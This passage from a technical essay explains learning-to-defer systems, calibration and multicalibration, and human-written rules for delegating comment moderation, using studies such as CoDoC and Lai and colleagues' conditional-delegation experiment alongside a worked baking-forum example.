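Their fix replaces the softmax with separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label and one for whether the person will be right. Each classifier outputs its own probability between 0 and 1. This lowered the calibration error to 3.01% without reducing accuracy, but the label probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

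Cao and colleagues proved that the problem arises with any loss of this form that treats "defer" symmetrically with the labels, so softmax itself is not the cause. Only one label can be correct, but the person's accuracy can be high whichever label that is. Their version keeps softmax for the labels and handles "defer" separately. Let *A* be the positive score of the top label, *B* the total for all the other labels, and *D* the score for "defer". The top label's probability is *A*/(*A* + *B*), and the person's estimated accuracy is *D*/(*B* + *D*). Both stay between 0 and 1, and the person's is higher exactly when *D* is greater than *A*, so the system can still choose the option with the largest score.

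One test used images from 100 classes and a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time on 60 of the classes and guessed on the rest.

| Method | System's error | Coverage | Calibration error of the expert's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original extra output | 18.7% | 40.3% | 11.1% |
| Separate yes-or-no classifiers | 19.6% | 70.4% | 7.3% |
| Softmax with "defer" handled separately | 19.3% | 84.7% | 6.0% |

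The two methods have similar errors, but the original sends almost 60% of the images to the expert, while the newest sends about 15%. For a forum short of moderators, this difference matters more than the calibration error. On a hate-speech dataset, the newest method had an error of 8.1% at 82% coverage, compared with 8.7% at 70% coverage for the original.

*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) also reduced unnecessary deferrals by giving the rule information about diagnostic uncertainty. When detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the system deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of sick patients found, stayed at 0.96.

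### Learning from clinicians' records

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model often can't retrain it, for legal or technical reasons. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) therefore built CoDoC, which learns only the deferral rule and leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023.

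For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis, established by a biopsy, for example. It never receives the image. From these records it estimates how the clinician compares with the model at each score. It smooths the estimates across neighboring scores so that a few unusual cases don't create a spurious band for deferral. The hospital chooses how to weigh sensitivity, the share of sick patients found, against specificity, the share of healthy patients cleared. CoDoC then defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician has the advantage. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) illustrates these scores as a band in the middle, between the very low and very high scores where the model decides.

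The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Standard double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
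| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

CoDoC reduced the workload from 2.1 readings per case to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives. The rounded specificities in the table give a slightly smaller reduction, from 39 to 31 per 1,000 women without cancer.

A direct search for the best pair of thresholds, using the same records, gave nearly identical results to CoDoC when data were plentiful. CoDoC's smoothing helped on an American dataset with only 26 cancers available for training. On that dataset CoDoC, using a different diagnostic model, matched the single reader's sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with 53% fewer readings. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from setting the band by the clinicians' record, and the exact method of setting it matters mainly when records are scarce.

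CoDoC doesn't always help. Dvijotham and colleagues tried it with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, on data from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of them but did nothing useful for the two most accurate. To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers allowed up to ten separate score bands and fitted them to the test data. Even with this advantage, the results were barely better than those of the two systems alone, so a rule using only the score could do little to improve them. A rule that also used the X-ray might find cases that the radiologists judge better.

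In the British data, the diagnostic model's specificity was significantly worse than the readers' among women over 70. CoDoC had no access to age, but it deferred more of these women to a reader and recovered much of the loss, though it did not outperform the reader. A rule that used age might have recovered more by sending all of them to a reader.

All of these tests used historical records, and none deferred a patient's case to a person during actual care. The calculations assume that readers would give the same opinions if they saw only the cases the model found difficult.

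Medicine has another advantage over moderation, because a biopsy can show that the doctor was wrong. If the baking forum treats its moderators' decisions as the correct labels, they will appear to be right every time. Then *h* is 1 for every comment, and the comparison rule reduces to a threshold on the model's confidence. To learn where its moderators make mistakes, the forum would need independent judgments of the same comments, such as from a panel.

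### A region nobody can read

The comments for which *h*(*x*) − *p*(*x*) is greater than *a* form a region of the input space. Nalisnick and colleagues center their analysis on this region because the deferral rule must locate it, and the region's shape determines how finely calibrated the rule must be. They also note that most learning-to-defer systems estimate the person's accuracy from the input alone. The deferral rule of Keswani and colleagues likewise uses the input's features and not the classifier's confidence. By the definitions used for the baking forum, these systems are closer to region rules than to output rules.

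But the model isn't necessarily trustworthy in the part of the input space that such a system leaves to it. The system leaves the comment about raw dough to the model, which is wrong about one in five comments like it, because the moderators are wrong about three in ten. Someone listing topics on which to trust the model would be unlikely to include health claims. The learned region shows where using the model is better than asking the person, once the cost of asking is included, and it can contain inputs on which both perform poorly.

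Nobody can write the region down, either, because it exists only as the weights of a network (28 layers deep in the image experiments of Verma and Nalisnick). The forum has to run the network to find out whether a comment belongs to the region. A moderator who asks which comments the machine will handle next month can't get an answer like "the ones containing *idiot*". The forum could run the rule on old comments and look for patterns, much as Madras and colleagues counted deferrals by age and sex, but that covers only the groups someone thought to check. Retraining can also change the region without anyone noticing. CoDoC is easier to describe, because a hospital can announce the band of scores in advance, though not which patients will fall into it.

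Some researchers have tried to make learned deferral easier to follow, either with decision trees that produce readable regions or with explanations of individual decisions. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, call conventional learning to defer "typically opaque". Their network first predicts concepts that people understand, such as "red" and "round", and then uses only those concepts to predict the label, such as "apple". It can defer on a concept or on the label. When it defers on the label, a person can see which concepts led to the deferral. With a handful of concepts, someone could list every combination that leads to a deferral, but one of their datasets, of birds, has 112 concepts, which is far too many for such a list.

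## What calibration guarantees, and for which groups of inputs

The comparison rule requires the chance that the model is right about a particular comment and the chance that a moderator is. Nobody can observe either, because each comment comes up once and the answer is right or wrong. The forum can only count how often the model is right over a set of comments, and the count depends on which comments are in the set.

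### Calibration relative to a grouping

A grouping, Φ, sorts inputs into groups, and Φ(*x*) is the group that contains *x*. By the definition that Nalisnick and colleagues use, a model is calibrated with respect to Φ if, for every input *x* and label *y*,

predicted probability of *y* for *x* = P(*y* | Φ(*x*)).

The right-hand side is how often the label occurs in that group.

If all comments form a single group, even the classifier that always answers 0.1 is calibrated, whereas giving each comment its own group requires the classifier to output the true probabilities. Machine-learning papers usually group inputs by the model's confidence. This doesn't guarantee calibration within smaller sets of the comments scored 0.90, such as those that mention a religion or those from threads about sourdough.

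Multicalibration extends the promise to many such sets at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it as a safeguard against discrimination. They imagine a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. The prediction is calibrated for the community as a whole, yet it shuts out the members who would have repaid. To rule this out, they choose a collection *C* of sets of people and a tolerance α. For every set *S* in *C* and every predicted value *v*, they require that

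| *v* − average true probability among members of *S* who received *v* | ≤ α,

with an allowance for a small part of each set. The sets may overlap. A comment from a new member that contains "idiot" belongs to the set of comments by new members and to the set of comments with that word, and the probabilities have to be right on average in both.

If *C* included every possible set, it would include each single comment, and the requirement would amount to perfect prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit *C* to fairly large sets that a simple computation can pick out, such as those defined by combinations of four attributes. They give an algorithm that corrects an existing predictor on these sets without making it less accurate. Their first bound on the number of labelled examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, but halving α multiplies it by 64. They then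 improve this bound, but it still grows much faster as α shrinks than as sets are added.

### Same score, different reliability

Suppose the classifier assigns a confidence of 0.90 to 1,000 of the baking forum's comments. Half come from recipe threads (group A), where the classifier is right 98% of the time, and half from threads about diets (group B), where it is right 82% of the time. It gets 900 of the 1,000 right, so it is perfectly calibrated by confidence. The moderators are right 90% of the time in both groups, and for simplicity, we ignore the cost of their time.

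| Who decides | Expected errors in A | Expected errors in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier decides everything | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Moderators decide everything | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Classifier decides A, moderators decide B | 10 | 50 | 60 |

A confidence threshold can only produce one of the first two rows, since all the comments have the same score. Splitting them at random also gives 100. A region rule based on thread type gives 60.

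Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study grouping loss, the loss that comes from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. Here each comment's confidence is 0.08 too high or too low, so the grouping loss, measured as average squared error, is 0.0064. The ordinary calibration error is zero because, as *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) explains, errors above and below the score cancel out. Detecting grouping loss requires comparing error rates between subgroups with the same score. This gives only a lower bound, because a better way of dividing the cases might reveal more loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in modern vision and language networks, especially on data unlike the training data.

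Real groups can be worse off than B. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) raised the confidence threshold on five datasets and measured accuracy on the cases the model kept. Average accuracy rose on all five. When the task was to identify hair color in celebrity photographs, accuracy fell in the worst group. When the task was to detect toxic online comments, with groups that depended on whether a comment mentioned Christianity, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose in every group, but by different amounts. With only half the cases kept, it rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

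The models had learned shortcuts. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, whom a hospital most needs to find because they may not have been treated yet. A model can make such errors with high confidence, and then a confidence threshold doesn't catch them.

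Jones and colleagues also proved when raising a threshold lowers a group's accuracy. Their result uses the model's confidence in each case, counted as positive if the model is right and negative if it is wrong. If these numbers are distributed symmetrically within a group, and the distribution satisfies a mild condition on its shape, then the effect depends on how often the model is right without a threshold. Raising the threshold improves the group's accuracy if the model is right at least half the time, and lowers it otherwise. To address this, they trained the model to minimize its loss on the worst group. This brought the groups' accuracies closer together, and a threshold then improved accuracy in every group, but the training required a group label for every example.

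That work used older networks. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. On photographs of birds against land or water, they set one threshold so that each model would answer about 80% of the time. When they used a standard score, which is the gap between the top two classes, coverage in the group answered least often was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. Using the top class's raw score instead cut the difference to between 4 and 6 points, although overall error rose by about 2 points. On a second dataset, the same change raised the error in the worst group by 5 to 7 points. No score seems to be fairer everywhere. Sahoo and colleagues prove that coverage is equal across groups at every threshold only when the score is statistically independent of the group.

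Unequal coverage can be appropriate in deferral. The forum should defer more diet comments than recipe comments because the moderators are better at them, although members in the diet threads then wait longer for a decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that withholding predictions can widen existing disparities where uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

### Putting the region into the score

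Multicalibration over the two types of thread would change the classifier's confidence to 0.98 in A and 0.82 in B. With a threshold of 0.90, the forum would then make the same decisions as under the region rule, with 60 errors. It would still be using an output rule, but the output would now reflect the region.

Meta does this on a large scale. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires a list of the features that might matter, but not of the groups. It trains a set of decision trees to correct the original model, and gives them the model's prediction as an extra feature, so a branch can pick out, say, diet threads with a score above 0.85. Correcting one part of the input space can introduce errors in another, so the method repeats the process with the corrected predictions until the loss on held-out data stops improving. If the first round doesn't help,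 the method keeps the original model.

Tax and colleagues compared the method with Platt scaling, which fits one S-shaped curve to all the scores regardless of group. In live tests on 27 models, the method did significantly better on 24. On more than 120 other models, it lowered the calibration error for 86% and improved log loss, a standard measure of how good probabilities are, for 89%. These figures suggest that miscalibrated regions are common in working systems. How much a deferral rule would gain depends on how many corrections move a case across the threshold.

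### Same region, different scores

A region rule can lose just as much. In another 1,000 comments, all from threads about kitchen equipment, the classifier gives half a confidence of 0.98 and half 0.62, and it is right at those rates. The moderators are right on about 80% of the comments in each half.

The classifier is correct on 80% of the inputs in the region. It makes 10 + 190 = 200 errors if it decides all of them, and the moderators would also make 200. A threshold anywhere between 0.62 and 0.98 leaves the clear half to the classifier and sends the doubtful half to the moderators, which reduces the total to 10 + 100 = 110 errors. A rule that assigns the whole region to either the classifier or the moderators can't achieve this reduction, however accurately it estimates their error rates over the region.

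Each kind of rule therefore ignores information that the other uses. If the forum receives both batches, a rule that uses only scores makes 100 + 110 = 210 errors, one that uses only regions makes 60 + 200 = 260, and one that uses both makes 60 + 110 = 170. If the forum knows the accuracies, using both can never do worse than using one, because the forum could always ignore the other. In practice it has to estimate the accuracies, and dividing comments by both score and region leaves fewer labelled comments in each group, which makes overfitting more likely.

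### How fine the groups have to be

The forum needs fine groups only for some inputs, and Nalisnick and colleagues work out which. They take the comparison rule, with no penalty for asking the person, and assume that its estimate of the person's accuracy is calibrated with respect to some grouping that puts inputs with different model outputs in different groups. They state in Theorem 4.1 that, exact ties aside, the rule has the lowest expected error if and only if no group mixes inputs on which the person is better with inputs on which the model is better.

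Suppose the classifier has a confidence of 0.90 on 500 quarrels and 500 health claims, and is correct on 90% of each. The moderators are correct on 99% of the quarrels and 75% of the health claims. If the deferral rule puts all 1,000 comments in one group, it estimates the moderators' accuracy at 87%. This is correct on average, but because it is below 90%, the rule leaves every comment to the classifier, which makes 100 errors. Grouping the comments by topic sends the quarrels to the moderators, who make 5 errors, and leaves the health claims to the classifier, which makes 50, for a total of 55. If the moderators' accuracy is the same every day, grouping by day of the week also gives a perfectly calibrated estimate but still results in 100 errors. And if the moderators were 98% accurate on some quarrels and 100% on others, separating them would improve the estimates without changing any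 decisions, since both figures are above 90%.

The theorem assumes the model's confidence is its true chance of being right, so only the person's accuracy can lead to wrong deferrals. In the recipe and diet threads, the moderators' accuracy was the same everywhere, but the classifier's confidence was wrong within each group. A forum therefore has to check both the moderators' accuracy and the classifier's confidence.

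Nalisnick and colleagues therefore conclude that a deferral rule should receive the model's output as well as the input, as it did in the original system by Madras and colleagues. Without the output, the rule's grouping of inputs would have to reproduce the model's distinctions and also separate out the inputs on which the person does better than the model.

They also point out that the more finely an expert's skill varies from case to case, the more finely the deferral rule must track it. In the extreme case, the rule would contain so much of the expert's knowledge that it might make the expert unnecessary.

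### When the person knows something the rule can't see

Private information limits this. Suppose a deferral rule cannot distinguish between 1,000 comments in which one member insults another. The classifier classifies 80% of them correctly, whether or not the moderators know the two members. The moderators know both members in 400 cases, and are right in 99% of those. In the other 600 they don't, and are right in only 65%.

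The moderators' average accuracy is 78.6%, slightly below the classifier's, so the best available rule leaves all 1,000 comments to the classifier and makes 200 errors. A rule based on which members the moderators know would defer those members' 400 comments and make 124 errors, 4 by the moderators and 120 by the classifier. More training data would not eliminate the 76 additional errors, because nothing in the data shows whether the moderators know a member.

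Making the moderators a little better doesn't solve the problem. If they were right about 70% of the unfamiliar pairs, they would average 81.6%, and the best rule would defer everything and make 184 errors, still 60 more than necessary. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the excess disappears only if the private information never changes whether the model or the moderator is more likely to be right. If the moderators were right about 85% of the unfamiliar pairs, for example, the rule could defer all the insults without making unnecessary errors.

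Some researchers regard combining the person's answer with the model's as the more natural solution when the person has a lot of private information, but that requires a person to read every comment. A forum might do better to make some of that information available to the model, for instance by letting moderators keep a list of members who like to trade insults. It would first have to find out where its moderators know something the model doesn't. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use multicalibrated groups to answer this question for radiologists in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*.

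### Two calibrated judges

Following whichever of the two is more confident doesn't work in general, even if the moderators state their confidence and are perfectly calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider any fixed rule that turns the calibrated probabilities of two or more judges into a yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same judge, it does worse than the least accurate judge in some situations.

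Suppose the classifier has a confidence of 0.90 on all 1,000 comments, while the moderators' accuracy is 0.95 on half of them and 0.85 on the rest.

| Moderators' confidence | Comments | Moderators right | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 475 | 500 |
| 0.85 | 500 | 425 | 400 |

The moderators and the classifier are both calibrated, and each gets 900 comments right in total. Following the more confident one means using the moderators' answers in the first row and the classifier's in the second, which gives 475 + 400 = 875 correct answers. Doing the opposite gives 925. The classifier's confidence of 0.90 matches its accuracy over all the comments but not in either row, because its calibration doesn't hold within groups defined by the moderators' confidence.

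The theorem has one exception. A calibrated judge who is completely certain is always right, whatever the other judge predicts. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one judge decide and having the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes. A probability of 0.95 isn't enough for this, since the true probability may be very different once we know what the other judge predicted.

The solution is to have records of how both the classifier and the human judged the same cases, along with the correct answers. Learning to defer uses such records. A forum would not have them if it measured its classifier's accuracy on one sample of comments and its moderators' accuracy on another, even if both measurements were accurate.

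### Showing the probability to a moderator

The forum might also show the classifier's probability next to each comment it defers. Whether that helps depends on another way of grouping comments, by what the moderator already believes about them. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a sensible person becomes more willing to act as either the model's probability or their own suspicion rises. They prove that in some situations nobody who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the comments the person finds more suspicious do break the rules more often.

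Here is one such situation, with 200 deferred comments.

| Classifier's probability of a violation | Moderator's own suspicion | Comments | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Low | 60 | 4 |
| 0.4 | High | 40 | 36 |
| 0.6 | Low | 60 | 48 |
| 0.6 | High | 40 | 12 |

The classifier is calibrated, with 40 violations in 100 comments at 0.4 and 60 in 100 at 0.6. But the comments at 0.6 that the moderator also finds suspicious are mostly harmless, perhaps because crude jokes raise both the score and the moderator's suspicion. The best policy removes only the comments in the two middle rows and makes 32 errors. To follow it, a moderator would have to remove a suspicious comment at 0.4 and leave up an equally suspicious one at 0.6, which hardly anyone would think of doing. The best policy without this reversal also removes the comments in the last row and makes 48 errors.

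Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model human-aligned if the true chance of a violation never falls when the predicted probability and the person's suspicion both rise or stay the same. If any decreases are small, the loss from a sensible policy is also small. They also prove that multicalibration over groups defined by the person's confidence is enough to make a model human-aligned. In the example, the forum would show 0.07 and 0.80 to a moderator with low suspicion, and 0.90 and 0.30 to one with high suspicion. This would require moderators to state their suspicion before seeing the number.

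An initial analysis used 15,063 existing judgments by 471 people on four tasks. People who saw the model's confidence did better on every task than they had without it. They outperformed the model working alone on only one task, naming the city in a photograph, where there was hardly any misalignment. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 703 participants played a card game. Each participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn from the whole pile, then saw the AI's probability and could revise the guess. In three of the groups, the AI was calibrated by design, and the experimenters controlled the alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When the first guess was wrong for the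 pile, people in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. Some of this difference may come directly from the cards people saw. A fourth group saw cards chosen as in the worst-aligned group, but with multicalibrated probabilities. Multicalibration cut the largest misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved the guesses by only about 2 points.

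People can also correct some miscalibration on their own. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants judged over 50 trials whether an AI's answer was right, based only on its stated confidence. After each trial, they learned whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time.

| AI's stated confidence | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
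| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

Confidence that was too high or too low did no lasting harm. When confidence was reversed, 44% of participants still failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. This fits the distinction between the level of the scores and their order, since people learned to shift the level but many could not reverse the order.

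Forum moderators would find such a correction harder to learn, because they seldom find out whether a decision was right, let alone immediately. A single correction also wouldn't help them with the recipe and diet threads, since a confidence of 0.90 is too low in one and too high in the other. The experiment doesn't show whether people can learn a separate correction for each kind of case, because its participants had only the confidence number to judge by.

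The best-calibrated probabilities may not be the best for training moderators. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, practised with a model that was 94% accurate, and then took a test without it. Some saw the model's original, underconfident probabilities, some saw recalibrated ones that were usually close to 0 or 1, and some saw only its answers. Only the group that saw the original probabilities became better calibrated, mainly because they gave fewer extreme estimates. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups.

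### What an audit of a region buys

To use any of these rules, the forum has to measure accuracy in particular groups. Suppose it draws 100 comments at random from a region, has a panel label them, and finds that the classifier is right about 95. With *s* for the share that was right, *n* for the number checked and *z* = 1.96, a common formula, the Wilson interval, gives the 95% range for the true accuracy as

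[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

| Right answers | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25 of 25 | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| 95 of 100 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| 380 of 400 | 0.92 to 0.97 |

Checking four times as many comments roughly halves the width of the interval. Sahoo and colleagues use the same formula for their groups, and don't report the worst group's error if the model answered fewer than 25 images in any group. A model that answers all 25 correctly could still have a true accuracy of 87% on that group.

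How many comments the forum should check depends on how accurate its moderators are. They are right 88% of the time on average, so if the classifier gets 95 out of 100 checked comments right, that is just enough to conclude that it is better than their average. If the moderators are right about 92% of the comments in this region, 95 out of 100 isn't enough, but 380 out of 400 just about is. The forum counts reading one comment as equivalent to 0.03 errors, so 400 checks count as 12 errors with one reader and 36 with a panel of three. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, giving it a comment instead of an average moderator saves 0.07 errors, plus reading time equivalent to another 0.03. After 360 comments, these savings equal the 36 errors counted for the panel's checks.

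The number of labelled comments needed grows quickly with the number of groups. If the forum divided its comments into 20 topics and 10 levels of confidence, 10,000 labelled comments would leave an average of 50 in each of the 200 groups. The table shows how little can be established from 50 comments. Checking more groups also lets more of them pass by luck. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 90% in each of 100 regions, and the forum trusts every region where it is right on at least 95 of 100 sampled comments. About six regions will pass by chance. Testing the regions that passed on a second sample would expose most of these.

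An audit also measures only the average accuracy over the region, for the mix of comments it contained at the time. An audit of the kitchen equipment threads would correctly measure an accuracy of about 80%, and the forum would have no reason to suspect that accuracy was 98% on half the comments. Sorting the same labelled comments by confidence would show this without any extra labelling.

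## Trustworthy regions written down by people

The baking forum could also ask its moderators which kinds of posts the classifier handles well, and let it act only on those. This is called conditional delegation. Lai and colleagues tested whether people can write useful lists of words to identify such posts.

### The form of the rule

Each rule has the form "if a comment contains the word X and the model predicts that the comment is toxic, act on the prediction," which in the study meant reporting the comment. The rule combines two simpler systems, a keyword filter and the model acting alone. Here is a day on the baking forum with "idiot" as the only listed word.

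| System | Reports a comment if | Reports | Correct reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | It contains "idiot" | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Model alone | The model predicts a violation | 1,000 | 625 | 62.5% |
| Conditional delegation | Both | 44 | 42 | 95% |

Conditional delegation reports only comments that both other systems would report, so it can't catch more violations than either of them. It helps by dropping false alarms. Here it drops 36 of the keyword filter's reports, 30 of which were harmless comments like the one about the sunken loaf.

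The rule uses the text and the model's predicted label, but not the label's probability. If two comments contain "idiot" and the model gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, the system reports both.

The model's "acceptable" predictions have no effect, since the system leaves those comments alone, just as it does comments without a listed word. If the forum wanted a person to read every comment the system didn't report, this list would reduce its moderators' reading by only 44 comments a day. To reduce it further, they would need a second list for regions where they trust the model to clear comments.

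Adding a model to a keyword filter also helps little if the model reacts to the same words. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, the live-streaming site Twitch's automated moderation tool. In one dataset, nearly 73% of the harmless comments that AutoMod flagged contained profanity, and the researchers suspect that it relies too heavily on swear words. If a model flags almost every comment that contains a certain swear word, a conditional delegation rule for that word does nearly the same thing as a keyword filter.

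### The experiment

Lai and colleagues trained their model on about 70,000 Wikipedia comments. One part of the model picks out a few words from a comment, and another part predicts from those words alone whether the comment is toxic. The selected words therefore show what the prediction depends on.

The researchers tested the rules on 23,000 other Wikipedia comments, which resembled the training data, and on 22,000 comments from a Reddit hate-speech dataset, which did not. The model's F1 score fell from about 0.8 on Wikipedia to about 0.6 on Reddit.

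They first used the true labels to check that trustworthy regions existed. For every word that appeared in at least 100 comments, they calculated the precision of a conditional delegation rule based on that word. On both datasets, each of the ten best words gave higher precision than the model alone. Choosing the best words and measuring them on the same comments somewhat overstates their precision, but the result still suggests that good rules existed.

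They then recruited 240 crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 30 for each combination of dataset and interface. The analysis excluded six who did too badly on simple trial questions, which left 234. Of these, 149 said they knew little or nothing about content moderation. Each participant could search for a word, read comments that contained it and add the word to a list. The four interfaces differed in what they displayed.

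| Condition | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Manual | The comments only, and their words became a plain keyword filter |
| Predicted labels | The comments and the model's label for each one |
| Local explanations | The same, with highlights on the words behind each "toxic" prediction |
| Global explanations | All of this, plus a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often |

Participants did not see the true labels or the model's accuracy, because moderators who adopt an outside model often have neither for their own community. They had to submit at least ten rules, and most stopped soon after. The average was 10.6 rules in the manual condition and 12.3 with global explanations.

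The researchers measured precision in two ways. Average precision is the mean of the precisions of a participant's individual rules. Union precision treats the rules as one system:

union precision = toxic comments reported by at least one rule / all comments reported by at least one rule.

Average precision and union precision can differ a lot. Suppose one word produces 1,000 reports, of which 700 are correct, and nine rarer words produce 20 reports each, all correct and with no overlap. Average precision is 97%, but union precision is only 880 / 1,180, or about 75%, because most of the reports come from the common word.

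They also calculated a reward, the number of correct reports minus the number of false ones. Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 correct reports and lost 10 cents for every 100 false ones, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of $2. Adding a word increases the reward whenever more than half of the new reports it produces are correct.

The reward depends much more on coverage than precision does. On the baking forum, the rule for "idiot" has a reward of 42 − 2 = 40, while the model alone has 625 − 375 = 250. The forum would need seven such words, with no overlap between their reports, to do better than the model. Lai and colleagues compared the participants' precision with that of the model alone, but report no such comparison for the reward.

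### What the rules achieved

| Comparison | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, against the model alone | Higher on both measures | Higher on both measures |
| Average precision, against the keyword filter | Higher | No significant difference |
| Union precision, against the keyword filter | Higher | Lower with global explanations, otherwise no significant difference |
| Reward, against the keyword filter | Higher | Lower with global explanations, otherwise no significant difference |

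The study partly separates how much the model helps from how much people's knowledge of insults helps. On Wikipedia, the model alone was more precise than the keyword filter, and adding the participants' words made it more precise still. On Reddit, the participants' words did about as well without the model as with it, so most of the improvement over the model alone probably came from the choice of words.

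One of the best rules on Wikipedia was the word "you". A keyword filter for "you" would report a huge number of harmless comments, but the model was good at detecting when the word was part of an attack. On Reddit, two slurs accounted for most of the reward that anyone could earn. Nearly every comment in that dataset that contained them was toxic, so reporting all of those comments worked at least as well as using the model.

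The explanations helped people write rules faster but did not improve the rules. Participants who saw the list of frequent words wrote significantly more rules per minute than those who saw only predicted labels, and their rules overlapped much more with the words the model relied on. On Reddit, the rules' union precision was lower than in both the manual and predicted-labels conditions.

The list misled them because it ranked words by how often the model relied on them, not by how often the model was right. On Wikipedia, most of the 15 listed words gave better precision than the model alone, but on Reddit only six did. One common swear word was a good rule on Wikipedia but a poor one on Reddit, where people also use it in harmless comments. More than half of the Reddit participants who saw the model's predictions chose that word. In the manual condition, it was not among the ten most popular.

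Lai and colleagues suggest building such lists from a proxy for precision, such as the model's confidence. The model's output would help people choose the regions, but the finished rule would still not use the predicted probability.

### The comparison with a threshold

The study reports one result for a probability threshold. On Reddit, raising the threshold to 0.93 brought the model's precision up to only 0.58, or about two false alarms for every three correct reports. If the model had been calibrated on these comments, at least 93% of the reports would have been correct. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since the Reddit dataset was about hate speech and the model was trained on Wikipedia comments labeled differently. Even so, a Reddit moderator would have had to deal with the false alarms.

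This is a good reason not to trust that model's scores on Reddit. It doesn't show that regions are better than thresholds in general, because the study never let participants set a threshold and so didn't directly compare the two.

The comparison with the model alone also favors the word lists. A list can only remove some of the model's reports. Raising the threshold removes reports too, and where the scores are informative, it removes the less reliable ones first. A fairer test would raise the threshold until the model made as many reports as a participant's list left, then compare the precision of the two sets. On Wikipedia, where the model performed well, a higher threshold might have matched the lists.

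### Finding the regions without labels

The case for human-written regions depends on people being able to find the regions without labelled data, the regions staying reliable, and readable rules giving people control.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains why finding the regions would be valuable. A model that is too unreliable to use everywhere can still be useful to a person who knows where it works. Gans compares the model to a bridge in which spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the distance, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If anything over 6 metres is too dangerous, a person who can't see the supports should stay off the bridge, but someone who can see them could still use the short spans. Gans also shows that people learn where a model works slowly when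 tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks.

The crowdworkers found useful regions without labels, but insults are a favorable case. Most adults know many offensive words and can judge a comment by reading it, so participants were in effect labelling comments in their heads as they searched. A person without medical training couldn't do the same with chest X-rays. Participants also don't seem to have noticed when the task became harder. Their average confidence in their rules was 3.73 out of 5, with no significant difference between Wikipedia and Reddit.

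People can also assume that a model's success on one case carries over to others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people predicting whether a language model would answer a question correctly, then revising the prediction after seeing its answer to another question. They trained a model to predict these revisions and used it to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight language models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users who needed at least a 50% chance of success, but worst for users who needed 99%, because its correct answers made people too confident about other questions.

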